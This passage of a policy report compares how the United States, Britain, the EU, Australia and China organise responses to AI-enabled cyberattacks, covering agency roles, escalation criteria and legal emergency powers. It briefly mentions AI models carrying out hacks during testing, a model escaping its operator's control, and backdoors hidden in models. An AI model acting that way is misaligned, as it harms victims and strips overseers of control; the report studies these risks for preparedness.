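The definition also doesn't require an attacker, which matters because accidents and attacks can look alike at first. Matthews lists a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and disruption at banks among the November incidents, and officials said there was no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said no cyberattack was tied to the flight stoppage (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). Former FBI official Cynthia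 Kaiser told Matthews that rushed software updates were causing many of these outages, and she expected the mix of attacks and outages to continue for months or years. If so, lead agencies will spend part of each emergency determining whether there is an attacker for the FBI to pursue.

The agencies with leading roles can also be victims, as the FBI, ODNI and the Treasury were in November 2026. A newly hacked agency must repair its own network and work out which of its messages the intruders can read while it is supposed to be helping others. On 1 December, Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that four financial regulators had assured Congress of their vigilance after the Treasury breach. The plan assigns the Treasury to coordinate help for the finance sector but names no substitute if the Treasury cannot do so.

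### Would one commander do better?

Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, would give CISA more authority. In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, he argues that CISA acts as national coordinator but "lacks clear authoritative powers" to direct other agencies in a crisis. This gap in command would be most serious if an attack hit several sectors at once.

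Faulhaber's claim that no agency has final authority is true of some decisions but not all. CISA can already order civilian agencies to fix vulnerable systems. But it cannot tell the Department of Energy where to send its engineers, or tell the FBI to let a victim wipe its machines before agents have copied them.

Faulhaber also proposes a physical operations centre for the coordination group, mainly because a large attack could disrupt the phones and networks officials use to coordinate. Staff from CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments would work in one place. The centre would build on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme that brings together government, industry and foreign partners.

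The government could adopt either proposal without the other, and the operations centre is easier to justify. It needs a building, secure links and regular staff, but no agency has to give up power. Working face to face might also speed up information sharing, which agencies told GAO was slow. The centre would help only if representatives could commit their agencies' resources. If they had to call headquarters for permission, the centre would still depend on the phone lines it was meant to do without.

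The case for a single commander is weaker, partly because Faulhaber gives little evidence for it. Faulhaber says recent smaller incidents exposed poor coordination and leadership, but does not name the incidents or explain how a commander would have changed the outcome.

There are good reasons to leave most decisions with the sector agencies. Faulhaber notes that over 7,000 power plants feed three separate grids in the continental United States. The Department of Energy knows how those grids work, and a mistaken order to disconnect a control system could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. Sector agencies also know the companies involved, and a utility may share bad news sooner with officials it has dealt with for years than with a commander it has never met.

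Dividing the work among sector agencies could also be faster. If 200 organisations need decisions in one day, nine sector agencies can each handle about 22. A single office would have to handle all 200 and would still need to ask the sector agencies about most of them. More authority over federal agencies would also not extend to private companies, which can usually decline federal help.

Central command is more useful when sectors compete for the same thing. Suppose a cyberattack cuts the power, and a hospital and a water pumping station both need the one large generator left. The health department will request it for the hospital and the Environmental Protection Agency for the pumping station. Each may be right about its own sector, but somebody has to choose. A sensible compromise would let sector agencies run the response in their own sectors and give one named official the power to settle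 conflicts between them within hours. The Cyber Response Group can already resolve disputes, but PPD-41 sets no deadline for doing so.

A commander would help most against coordinated sabotage, which would produce many such conflicts but is the least certain of the dangers. A commander cannot make up for a shortage of responders during a flood of ordinary attacks.

### CISA after the cuts

CISA began 2025 with about 3,300 employees, and around 1,000 have since left, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). The total does not show how much the agency's ability to respond has suffered, because losing a hundred incident responders would do more harm in an emergency than losing a hundred administrators. In August, five members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to study the cuts because Congress did not know enough about them, according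 to *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026). In September, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA assess its workforce much as the military does.

CISA's budget is also in dispute. In 2025 the administration asked Congress to cut nearly $500 million from the agency's budget of about $3 billion. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects them to examine the agency's budget cuts aggressively. New money would take time to help because the agency would still have to recruit and train people.

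CISA's long-term leadership was also unsettled. While Andersen served as acting director, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir. At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). An acting director can lead an emergency response, but may find it harder to promise another agency help that a successor would have to deliver.

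In October, CISA published a strategy for the years to 2030 that includes a yearlong review of its own capabilities. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency as rebuilding after the staffing cuts. The strategy mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). That may matter less than it seems, because most of the work of responding to a break-in is the same whether or not the attacker used AI. The length of the review is more worrying, given how fast AISI's tests suggest AI hacking ability is growing.

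An internal CISA plan from November 2026 deals more directly with emergencies. It outlines what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It borrows terms from military and intelligence planning. Deciding in advance which facts must reach senior officials takes little effort and is useful, because staff can otherwise overwhelm them with unimportant reports in the first hours of an emergency. But the plan is guidance for CISA's own staff, so it can't require other agencies to send CISA anything.

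### The intelligence centre and the AI task force

The intelligence part of the 2016 arrangement is the least settled. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to dissolve the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center as part of a reorganisation that would halve the staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). PPD-41 assigns the intelligence lead to ODNI, acting through the centre, so ODNI would keep that role without it. But under the 2016 plan the centre also rates the severity of a possible significant incident jointly with the FBI's task force and CISA's centre. If ODNI's centre closes, someone else in ODNI has to help rate incidents, and the FBI and CISA need to know who that is before an emergency.

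On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult critical infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. These are the duties of a policy body, and the announcement did not make it a lead agency for cyber incidents. It could still help during an attack, because its staff should by then know whom to call at each AI developer.

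At *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, witnesses said more about preventing AI-enabled incidents than about who should lead the response. The hearing followed a series of hacks that AI models had carried out during testing. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make AI companies test their models for dangerous hacking abilities and report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, replied that existing law was enough if agencies enforced it, because people had set up and supervised the tests that went wrong.

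Plummer's proposal would give the government information it may now lack, but it could also increase the number of offices receiving reports. Unless Congress named one recipient or required recipients to share reports immediately, an AI company might report an attack to a regulator while the victims reported it to the FBI.

Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a former official in the National Cyber Director's office, came closest among the witnesses to addressing the question of leadership. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to illustrate the challenges, and urged Congress to "shore up our institutions".

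### Who would be in charge today?

If an attack stopped payments at several large banks in December 2026, and an AI developer discovered that the attackers were using its model, the FBI would lead the investigation and CISA would offer the banks technical help. ODNI would gather intelligence, possibly without the centre that PPD-41 names. The Treasury would coordinate with the banks, and the banks' regulators would make their own inquiries. If the banks were on the list of critical operators and the incident reached level 3, the government would have to form a coordination group.

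The roles overlap most around the AI developer, because PPD-41 does not cover such companies. The developer could reasonably call the FBI, CISA or the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton would be responsible for both intelligence support and the AI task force, and also for defending the intelligence agencies' own networks if the attackers reached them.

If the FBI wanted the developer to leave the attackers' accounts open for a day so that agents could watch them, and CISA wanted them closed immediately to protect other banks, neither agency could overrule the other. The dispute would go to the Cyber Response Group, but the National Cyber Director could also claim a role in settling it. PPD-41 gives the chair of that group to a White House cybersecurity coordinator or "an equivalent successor", and the first Trump administration abolished the coordinator post in 2018.

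The president can settle any such dispute, so the United States would probably get a decision quickly in a single serious incident. If ten incidents happened in the same week, the disputes would have to wait for the president and a few advisers, and agencies would act on their own judgement in the meantime.

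## How do other governments respond, alone and together?

Other governments also divide the response to a cyberattack among a technical agency, the police and the ministries for the affected sectors. They differ more in who declares a national incident, which ministry leads when several could, and whether their plans mention AI.

### The United Kingdom

Britain sorts cyber attacks into six categories by severity. The NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) explains that only the agency's incident team and law enforcement have the authority to assign a category. The most severe, category 1, is a national cyber emergency, an attack that causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The American scale runs in the opposite direction, so an American official could mistake a British "category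 1" for a minor incident.

Ministers lead the response in category 1, while the NCSC coordinates the technical work. The NCSC leads in categories 2 and 3, which include serious attacks on central government, essential services and large organisations. Police lead in the lowest categories, and an attack on a small organisation (category 5) usually goes to a regional or local force. Each definition describes a single attack, so, as in the United States, a wave of small break-ins might never count as a national emergency.

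In the UK, ministers meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. *The Amber Book*, the UK's crisis manual, reserves COBR for emergencies that have national effects across several sectors or that one department cannot coordinate alone. The Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office on whether to convene it. *The Amber Book* also tells departments to send people who can commit resources at short notice. The chair, often the prime minister, is supposed to set departmental priorities aside. Ministers' decisions in COBR bind the whole government, whereas a US coordination group cannot make decisions that do so.

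Below COBR, one department leads the response. The August 2023 version of the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* assigns cyberattacks according to what they disrupt, so the Treasury leads if banks stop working and the energy department leads if the power fails. It has no entry for AI. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response and advises the prime minister on which one to choose.

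The UK's detailed instructions are not public. Readers need to sign in to see the *Government Cyber Incident Response Plan (G-CIRP)*, which covers attacks across departments, and must email the Cabinet Office for the national framework above it. Restricting access leaves attackers less to study, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether either document deals with AI.

Britain had to use these arrangements on 26 November 2026, when an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department worked with the NCSC and closed its online services (Kelly, 2026, *DWP cyber attack*), but payments continued. Four days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", while Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this.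 Public evidence of AI's role is limited. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that the government had not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the committee's job is to pursue the benefits of AI while managing it safely. It is therefore a policy body, like the American Super Intelligence Force, and COBR would still run the response to an attack. The committee would be most useful if it settled, before an attack, what Britain would ask of an AI developer in an emergency. Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, but such calls are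 a poor substitute for a contact who is available at any hour.

### The European Union

The European Union has no equivalent of COBR, because each member state runs its own response. EU law counts an incident as large-scale if it is too much for one member state to handle or has a significant impact on at least two. The EU's cyber crisis blueprint, which its governments adopted in June 2025, describes how member states should work together on such incidents at three levels. National technical teams exchange details of the attack. Above them, the heads of national crisis authorities compare the situation in each country through a network called EU-CyCLONe. Ministers make the political decisions, and the country holding the rotating presidency of the Council can activate the EU's general crisis procedure.

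The network can help governments agree on what is happening, but it can't decide how Portugal handles an incident at a Portuguese hospital. The quality of the response therefore depends on 27 national arrangements. For example, the *National Cyber Emergency Plan* (2026) from Ireland's NCSC, a separate agency from the British one, sets up a structure for coordinating the government's response in line with Irish and European law. The plan is guidance and is not binding.

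The EU also has a Cybersecurity Reserve, made up of private companies that it pays to be available for serious incidents. A government that cannot cope alone can ask for their help, and so can some partner countries. If no emergency comes, the companies can do preparatory work such as testing networks, which partly avoids paying responders to sit idle. But the Reserve adds capacity only if its contracts guarantee staff whom the companies have not also promised to other customers.

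The blueprint treats an attack carried out with AI like any other cyber incident, but AI developers report incidents under separate rules. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares these rules with Chinese ones, the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office, while a hospital reports an attack to its national cyber authorities, so someone has to notice when the two reports describe the same event.

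### Australia and China

Australia's crisis management framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinating department to each type of hazard. For a cyber incident, the minister for cyber security leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. The governor-general can separately declare a national emergency on the prime minister's advice. Australia, like Japan, also has powers to intervene in some private companies' networks.

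In December 2025 the Australian government said it would handle AI incidents within this framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an advocacy charity, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that this won't work. Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, that definition doesn't cover it. The cyber minister might then lead the response by default, with the wrong experts involved.

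The argument holds for biological weapons and for a model that escapes its operator's control, but not for an AI-enabled cyberattack, which fits the existing definition. The more practical point, that AI developers and data centre operators do not know Australia's emergency officials, does apply to cyberattacks. Developers and operators might have to restrict access to a model or shut down a service within hours, so somebody needs to work out in advance who can authorise that and what else would stop working. A short AI annex to the cyber plan could do this for cyberattacks without a separate crisis plan.

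China names AI more explicitly in its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services.

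As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover AI-generated cyberattacks as well as tampering with a model or hiding a backdoor in it. A company should pass through the same four phases that Chinese law uses for floods and epidemics:

1. In prevention and preparedness, it makes plans and invests in safeguards.
2. In monitoring and early warning, it watches what users ask of its model and what the model produces, preferably with automated tools.
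3. In response and rescue, it acts quickly to contain the incident.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, it restores its service and reviews its own performance.

If hackers used a Chinese chatbot to write malicious code, its developer might notice the requests in the second phase and block the accounts in the third. The guidelines cover what the developer should do, but offer little help to a hospital that the code has already hit. A 2017 Chinese plan has the national internet regulator coordinate the response to a cyberattack on that scale, and provides for a national command headquarters in the most serious cases.

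Open Forum overstates China's readiness in calling it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparedness for AI emergencies underdeveloped, and find that its rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. These measures would strengthen the first two phases but do little for the last two.

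| | Who declares a national incident? | Who leads? | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House or two agencies can form a coordination group | FBI, CISA and ODNI, each for its own part | No |
| United Kingdom | NCSC sets the category; the prime minister's office decides on COBR | Ministers in category 1, the NCSC in 2 and 3 | Not in the list of lead departments |
| European Union | Each member state; the Council presidency can activate the EU crisis procedure | Each member state | No separate category in the cyber blueprint |
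| Australia | Governor-general, on the prime minister's advice | Minister for cyber security | Not as a separate hazard |
| China | National internet regulator | The regulator, or a command headquarters in the gravest cases | Yes |

A government can respond well to an AI-enabled attack under a plan that never mentions AI, as long as the plan lets officials treat many small attacks as one emergency and reach the AI developer quickly.

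### Warnings and borrowed responders

The simplest kind of joint action is a shared warning. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as Martin recalled in November. Such a warning takes little effort to issue, and it saves a company with offices in all five countries from comparing five sets of advice. But it doesn't provide security staff to a council that has none.

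Countries can also lend each other responders. Suppose five countries can each help 20 victims a week, and 100 organisations in one of them are attacked. Alone, that country needs five weeks to help them all. If the other four have no victims that week and send all their responders, it needs one. But if each country has 100 victims, the five countries together can still help only 100 of the 500 each week, so the work takes five weeks with or without an agreement. Mutual assistance therefore works well when an attack hits one country, but poorly when attacks are worldwide. In that case, sharing a fix or a written guide is more useful, because the country that shares it can still use it.

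The hardest cases are those in which the victims, the software maker and the AI developer are in different countries, because the victims' governments control neither the software patch nor the AI model. For example, a criminal group might use an American company's model to find a flaw in a German program for managing hospital records, and within two days lock the files of 30 clinics in Portugal and 25 in Kenya. The German company can write the patch but does not know which clinics are in trouble. The American company can see the attackers' requests and close their accounts, but it has no obligations to Kenya's health ministry. Portugal can ask for help from the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, but Kenya is not one of the partner countries that can.

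### When should an AI incident become an international one?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when a local problem needs an international response. An assessor applies them in order and can escalate the incident for international coordination, issue an alert so that countries share information or offer support, or discard the incident as needing no international response.

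| Criterion | What the assessor asks | The clinic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident are we? | Yes, if the developer shares its records |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for instance as military? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's parameters, or did the developer lose control? | No |
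| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Yes, so all 55 clinics count as one case |
| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised harm, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? | Assume level 4, because emergency wards have closed |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, the patch is in Germany and the accounts are in the United States |
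| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Perhaps, if the clinics have no backups |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a danger to others? | Not needed here |

The result is to escalate, because the harm reaches level 4 and has spread across borders. Without criterion 4, which links incidents that share a root cause, a single locked clinic would probably score too low, and Portugal and Kenya would each deal with a string of minor crimes. American planners could usefully borrow this test to decide which incidents are "related" under PPD-41.

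If researchers had caught the attackers before they locked any files, the incident could still have triggered an alert under criterion 8, but most existing laws would not have covered it. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 usually require confirmed harm before a developer must report, and treat each incident separately. California's thresholds include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Europe's rules for banks are more practical. A bank must add together incidents with the same cause, and the tests include effects on 100,000 clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

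Criterion 1 is the framework's weak point for cyberattacks. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have any records. The clinics would be just as badly off, but an assessor might discard the case because nobody could show that AI was involved. When Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, they discarded an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI involvement was unconfirmed. A government should use these criteria to decide whether to bring in AI developers and their regulators, but should call its foreign cyber partners without waiting for the result.

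The trial covered only ten cases, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 triggered immediate escalation, although none of the three conditions in criterion 3 obviously covers it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. The criteria also can't be applied without information about a danger, and Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

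### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Escalation helps only if the countries involved know what to do next. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting agreements in advance so they are ready when a crisis creates the will to sign them. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. They reached the final agreement faster because a full American draft had existed for years before the politics changed.

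Chatham House sets three conditions. Governments must settle the core of the agreement before a crisis, including the main obligations, the wording and roughly how to enforce it. The agreement must be made up of separate parts, so that governments can adapt it to the crisis that happens. And it should rely on existing bodies for enforcement as far as possible.

The Kigali example supports this only up to a point, because diplomats had years to reduce the use of refrigerants and the clinics have days. The American draft also sat unused until governments wanted it, and Chatham House accepts that the use of any draft still depends on political will. Modest agreements between agencies are therefore more promising for cyber emergencies than a treaty. For the clinics, an agreement of a few pages would be enough if it allowed the American developer to pass its records to response teams in Portugal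 and Kenya, named a contact in each country and settled who would pay for borrowed staff. Chatham House similarly says that institutions can write emergency protocols without waiting for states to agree on a treaty.

It also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, based in the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. They may be less suited to tasks such as rebuilding a hospital's network, so the teams would also need staff from national cyber agencies.

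Chatham House favours joint statements on who carried out an attack, and cites one by Britain and the EU in December 2024 that blamed Russia. But some of the evidence for such statements is classified. A government may know who was responsible only because it was spying on them, and it could lose that source by showing the evidence. If it withholds the evidence, a foreign partner must accept the claim on trust or stay out of the statement. It is usually easier to share what victims need most, such as the addresses the attackers used and traces of their tools, and governments can do that in the first hours, before they agree on who was responsible.

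### Access to the best models

Most countries have no frontier model developer, which limits what they can contribute. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group that included the US government, Britain's AISI, over 40 unnamed organisations and 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks. It later offered access to the EU. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that the remaining "middle powers" can either align with the United States or China, or coordinate with one another.

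Alignment may bring investment and better access in normal times, but it does not guarantee access in a crisis. In June 2026, a US government restriction cut foreign users off from two American models. Chatham House prefers coordination among middle powers. They could share information through the network of AI institutes, which includes Kenya and Japan, and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for talks during an emergency.

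A bloc has some bargaining power over a company that wants its customers, but much less over the US government, which can forbid the company to serve them. Coordination is still worthwhile, because much of the response does not depend on having the newest model. Middle powers could also jointly prepare to use open-weight models for defence, which no foreign government can switch off, although they are some months behind the best models.

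### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to negotiate a wider agreement when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The proposed Manchester Compact has four parts. People should be able to control AI and tell when it is going wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

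The Compact mainly aims to keep AI under human control, and does not promise help to a country under attack. Its most useful part for cyber emergencies is incident reporting, provided that developers' reports also reach the countries with victims. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law of its own. The drawback of waiting is that a domestic reporting duty could start sooner and give other countries something to copy.

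Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. The Compact would miss the companies with the most capable models if the United States stayed out, and the developers of the strongest open-weight models if China did. The two countries agreed in May 2026 to reopen government talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. But American officials suspect China-linked hackers of the CIA and FBI breaches, and neither government will readily describe its own weaknesses to the other. Britain can share AISI's expertise without waiting for either country, and Burnham has already offered it to other governments.

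## What can a government order in a cyber emergency?

The US government can order its own civilian agencies to patch or switch off computers, and in some emergencies it can give orders to large power companies. It has no general power to make a private company install a patch. As Faulhaber notes for CSIS, companies don't have to cooperate except under certain regulations, contracts and national emergency powers. Some of those emergency powers are older than the internet, and most require officials to first formally decide that particular conditions exist.

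| US power | Who uses it | On whom | For how long | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directive | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Civilian federal agencies | Until someone withdraws it | White House budget office can revise or repeal it |
| Emergency directive | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Civilian federal agencies | "Shortest period practicable" | Yearly report to Congress |
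| Subpoena to identify owners | CISA's director | Firms that hold customer records, such as internet providers | One request, for at most 20 systems | A court must enforce it if the firm refuses |
| Declaration of a significant incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody; it releases money and help | 120 days, renewable | Public notice and reports to Congress |
| Grid emergency order | Secretary of Energy, once the president identifies an emergency | Owners, operators and users of the main power grid | 15 days, renewable | The president must confirm that the emergency continues |
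| Section 706 of the Communications Act | President | Radio stations, and wired networks in war or under threat of war | While the emergency lasts; up to six months longer for wired networks | Owners receive compensation |
| Defense Production Act | President, usually through a department | Suppliers of goods and services | As long as the contract runs | Congress must periodically renew most of the act |
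| Emergency economic powers | President, usually through the Treasury | Foreign attackers, and people who deal with them | One year, renewable | Congress can end the emergency by law |

### Orders to federal agencies

CISA issues two kinds of order. A binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code defines as a "compulsory direction to an agency", usually sets a lasting rule, while an emergency directive deals with a particular threat. Under title 44 of the code, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat, flaw or incident puts an agency's information security at substantial risk. The directive can require "any lawful action" in running a system, including patching or disconnecting it.

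The secretary must give reasons, state how long the directive lasts and choose the least intrusive method that will work. The power covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems or the most sensitive military and intelligence ones. If a directive would be too slow against an imminent threat, the secretary can personally authorise CISA to use its own intrusion-blocking tools to protect agency systems. The secretary must notify the agency but doesn't need its consent, and must tell Congress within seven days.

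In June 2026 a CISA directive shortened patching deadlines to as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws. The directive doesn't bind contractors, so agencies have to check that their contracts let them comply, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management*. On Monday 26 October CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and ordered civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday, according to Greig (2026), *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. That deadline fell eight days after the patch came out.

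Agencies are legally required to obey CISA's directives, but many miss the deadlines. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) describes an inspector general's review of a directive on cloud security settings. Of 102 agencies, 88 missed the June 2025 deadline for making every required change, and 78 still had not complied by February 2026. The missing settings included basic ones, like requiring a second proof of identity at login.

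The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. But the law makes the White House budget office responsible for holding agencies to account, and that office can restrict an agency's technology spending. So the White House could put more pressure on agencies that miss deadlines without a new law. Agencies may also move faster when attackers are already breaking in, so these figures probably overstate how many would miss an emergency deadline.

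An agency also can't patch a device it doesn't know it has. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 large civilian agencies fully met the rules for listing their networked devices, such as building controls and hospital equipment, two years after the first lists were due. In July 2026 attackers disrupted water systems by changing the passwords on devices that control machinery. Starks's *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (2026) reports that a coalition wants CISA to issue a directive on such equipment. The directive would protect federal sites, but not the local utilities that supply most people's water.

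### Finding and helping private owners

CISA can often detect a vulnerable machine over the internet without knowing who owns it. The internet provider knows, but federal privacy law generally stops it from voluntarily giving a customer's name to the government. Since 2021, CISA's director has been able to issue a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to get the owner's name and contact details.

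CISA can use this subpoena power only for flaws that affect the kind of equipment critical infrastructure uses, such as industrial controllers. Congress expressly excluded home computers, phones and home routers. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 systems, so CISA would need at least 250 subpoenas to identify the owners of 5,000 exposed controllers. It must warn each owner within seven days of getting the name, but the owner can ignore the warning.

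Another 2021 law lets the secretary, after consulting the National Cyber Director, declare a significant incident when a serious attack has happened or is imminent and the government's ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. This declaration is separate from the severity rating that leads to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, so a group can exist without a declaration.

The declaration opens a recovery fund that can pay for technical help and replacement equipment, including for private victims. Congress provided $20 million a year for five years. If the whole $100 million were still available and split evenly among 200 victims, each would get $500,000, which might rebuild a small clinic's network but not a large hospital's.

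### Powers over electricity, communications and industry

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers the electric grid, comes closest to letting the government command a private company during an attack. Once the president has identified a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures without a hearing. For example, the secretary could tell a company to disconnect a control system from the internet or run a substation by hand. A company that breaks federal grid rules by obeying the order faces no penalty unless it was grossly negligent.

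But the attack must threaten equipment that the grid needs to work reliably. If criminals locked a power company's billing system and the lights stayed on, the secretary could not issue an order under section 215A. The section also generally excludes local distribution lines, so the secretary might be unable to give orders to a small town's utility even if its customers lost power.

Section 706 of the Communications Act is a much blunter power, which lets the president close or take over radio stations in a national emergency, and wired networks after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote the law for telephones and broadcasting, and lawyers disagree about how much of the internet it covers. It would be a poor tool in any case, because shutting down a network also cuts off the hospitals and engineers who need it to recover.

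The Defense Production Act lets the government make a company put an official contract ahead of its other contracts. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so officials could use the act to get replacement equipment to a hospital first. They might also use it when too many victims have hired the same few incident response firms, though this would not increase the number of responders. The act shields a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract. Because most of the act is temporary, officials need to check that its powers are still in force before relying on them in a plan.

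Under the emergency economic powers law of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, freeze the attackers' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. President Obama declared such an emergency over cyberattacks in 2015. Sanctions can make it harder for criminals to spend a ransom, but they don't remove attackers from a network. Victims may also break the law if they pay a sanctioned group. The government used a separate authority, export-control law, to restrict two AI models in June 2026.

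### Cleaning private machines with a court's permission

The government can sometimes remove malicious code from a private computer without asking its owner. The best-known case followed the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021. Intruders had left web shells on many of the servers. These small programs let someone send commands to a server over the internet, and they keep working after the owner patches the original vulnerability.

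Microsoft released patches on 2 March, and many owners installed them and removed the web shells. Hundreds of servers in the United States still had web shells in April. On 9 April a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to act for two weeks. Agents connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards.

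The agents removed only the web shells that the warrant covered. They did not install Microsoft's patch or look for anything else the intruders had left behind. If the owner did nothing, the server stayed vulnerable and another group could break in the next day. The operation was still worth doing because it removed a known danger from machines whose owners had failed to act for five weeks.

Since 2016, a single judge has been able to issue one warrant covering hacked computers in five or more federal court districts. Before that, the FBI might have needed a separate warrant in each district. But the rule applies only to computers already damaged in a crime, so agents can't use it to patch machines that are merely vulnerable. This limit is serious because attackers can start using a new flaw within 90 minutes.

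The FBI has since used similar warrants on home equipment. In December 2023 a court let it delete Chinese hackers' malicious code from hundreds of routers in homes and small offices and block the hackers from reconnecting. An owner could undo the block by restarting the router.

### Reporting incidents and sharing information

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, which had not happened by 10 November 2026. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). White House review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so it could last until the end of December.

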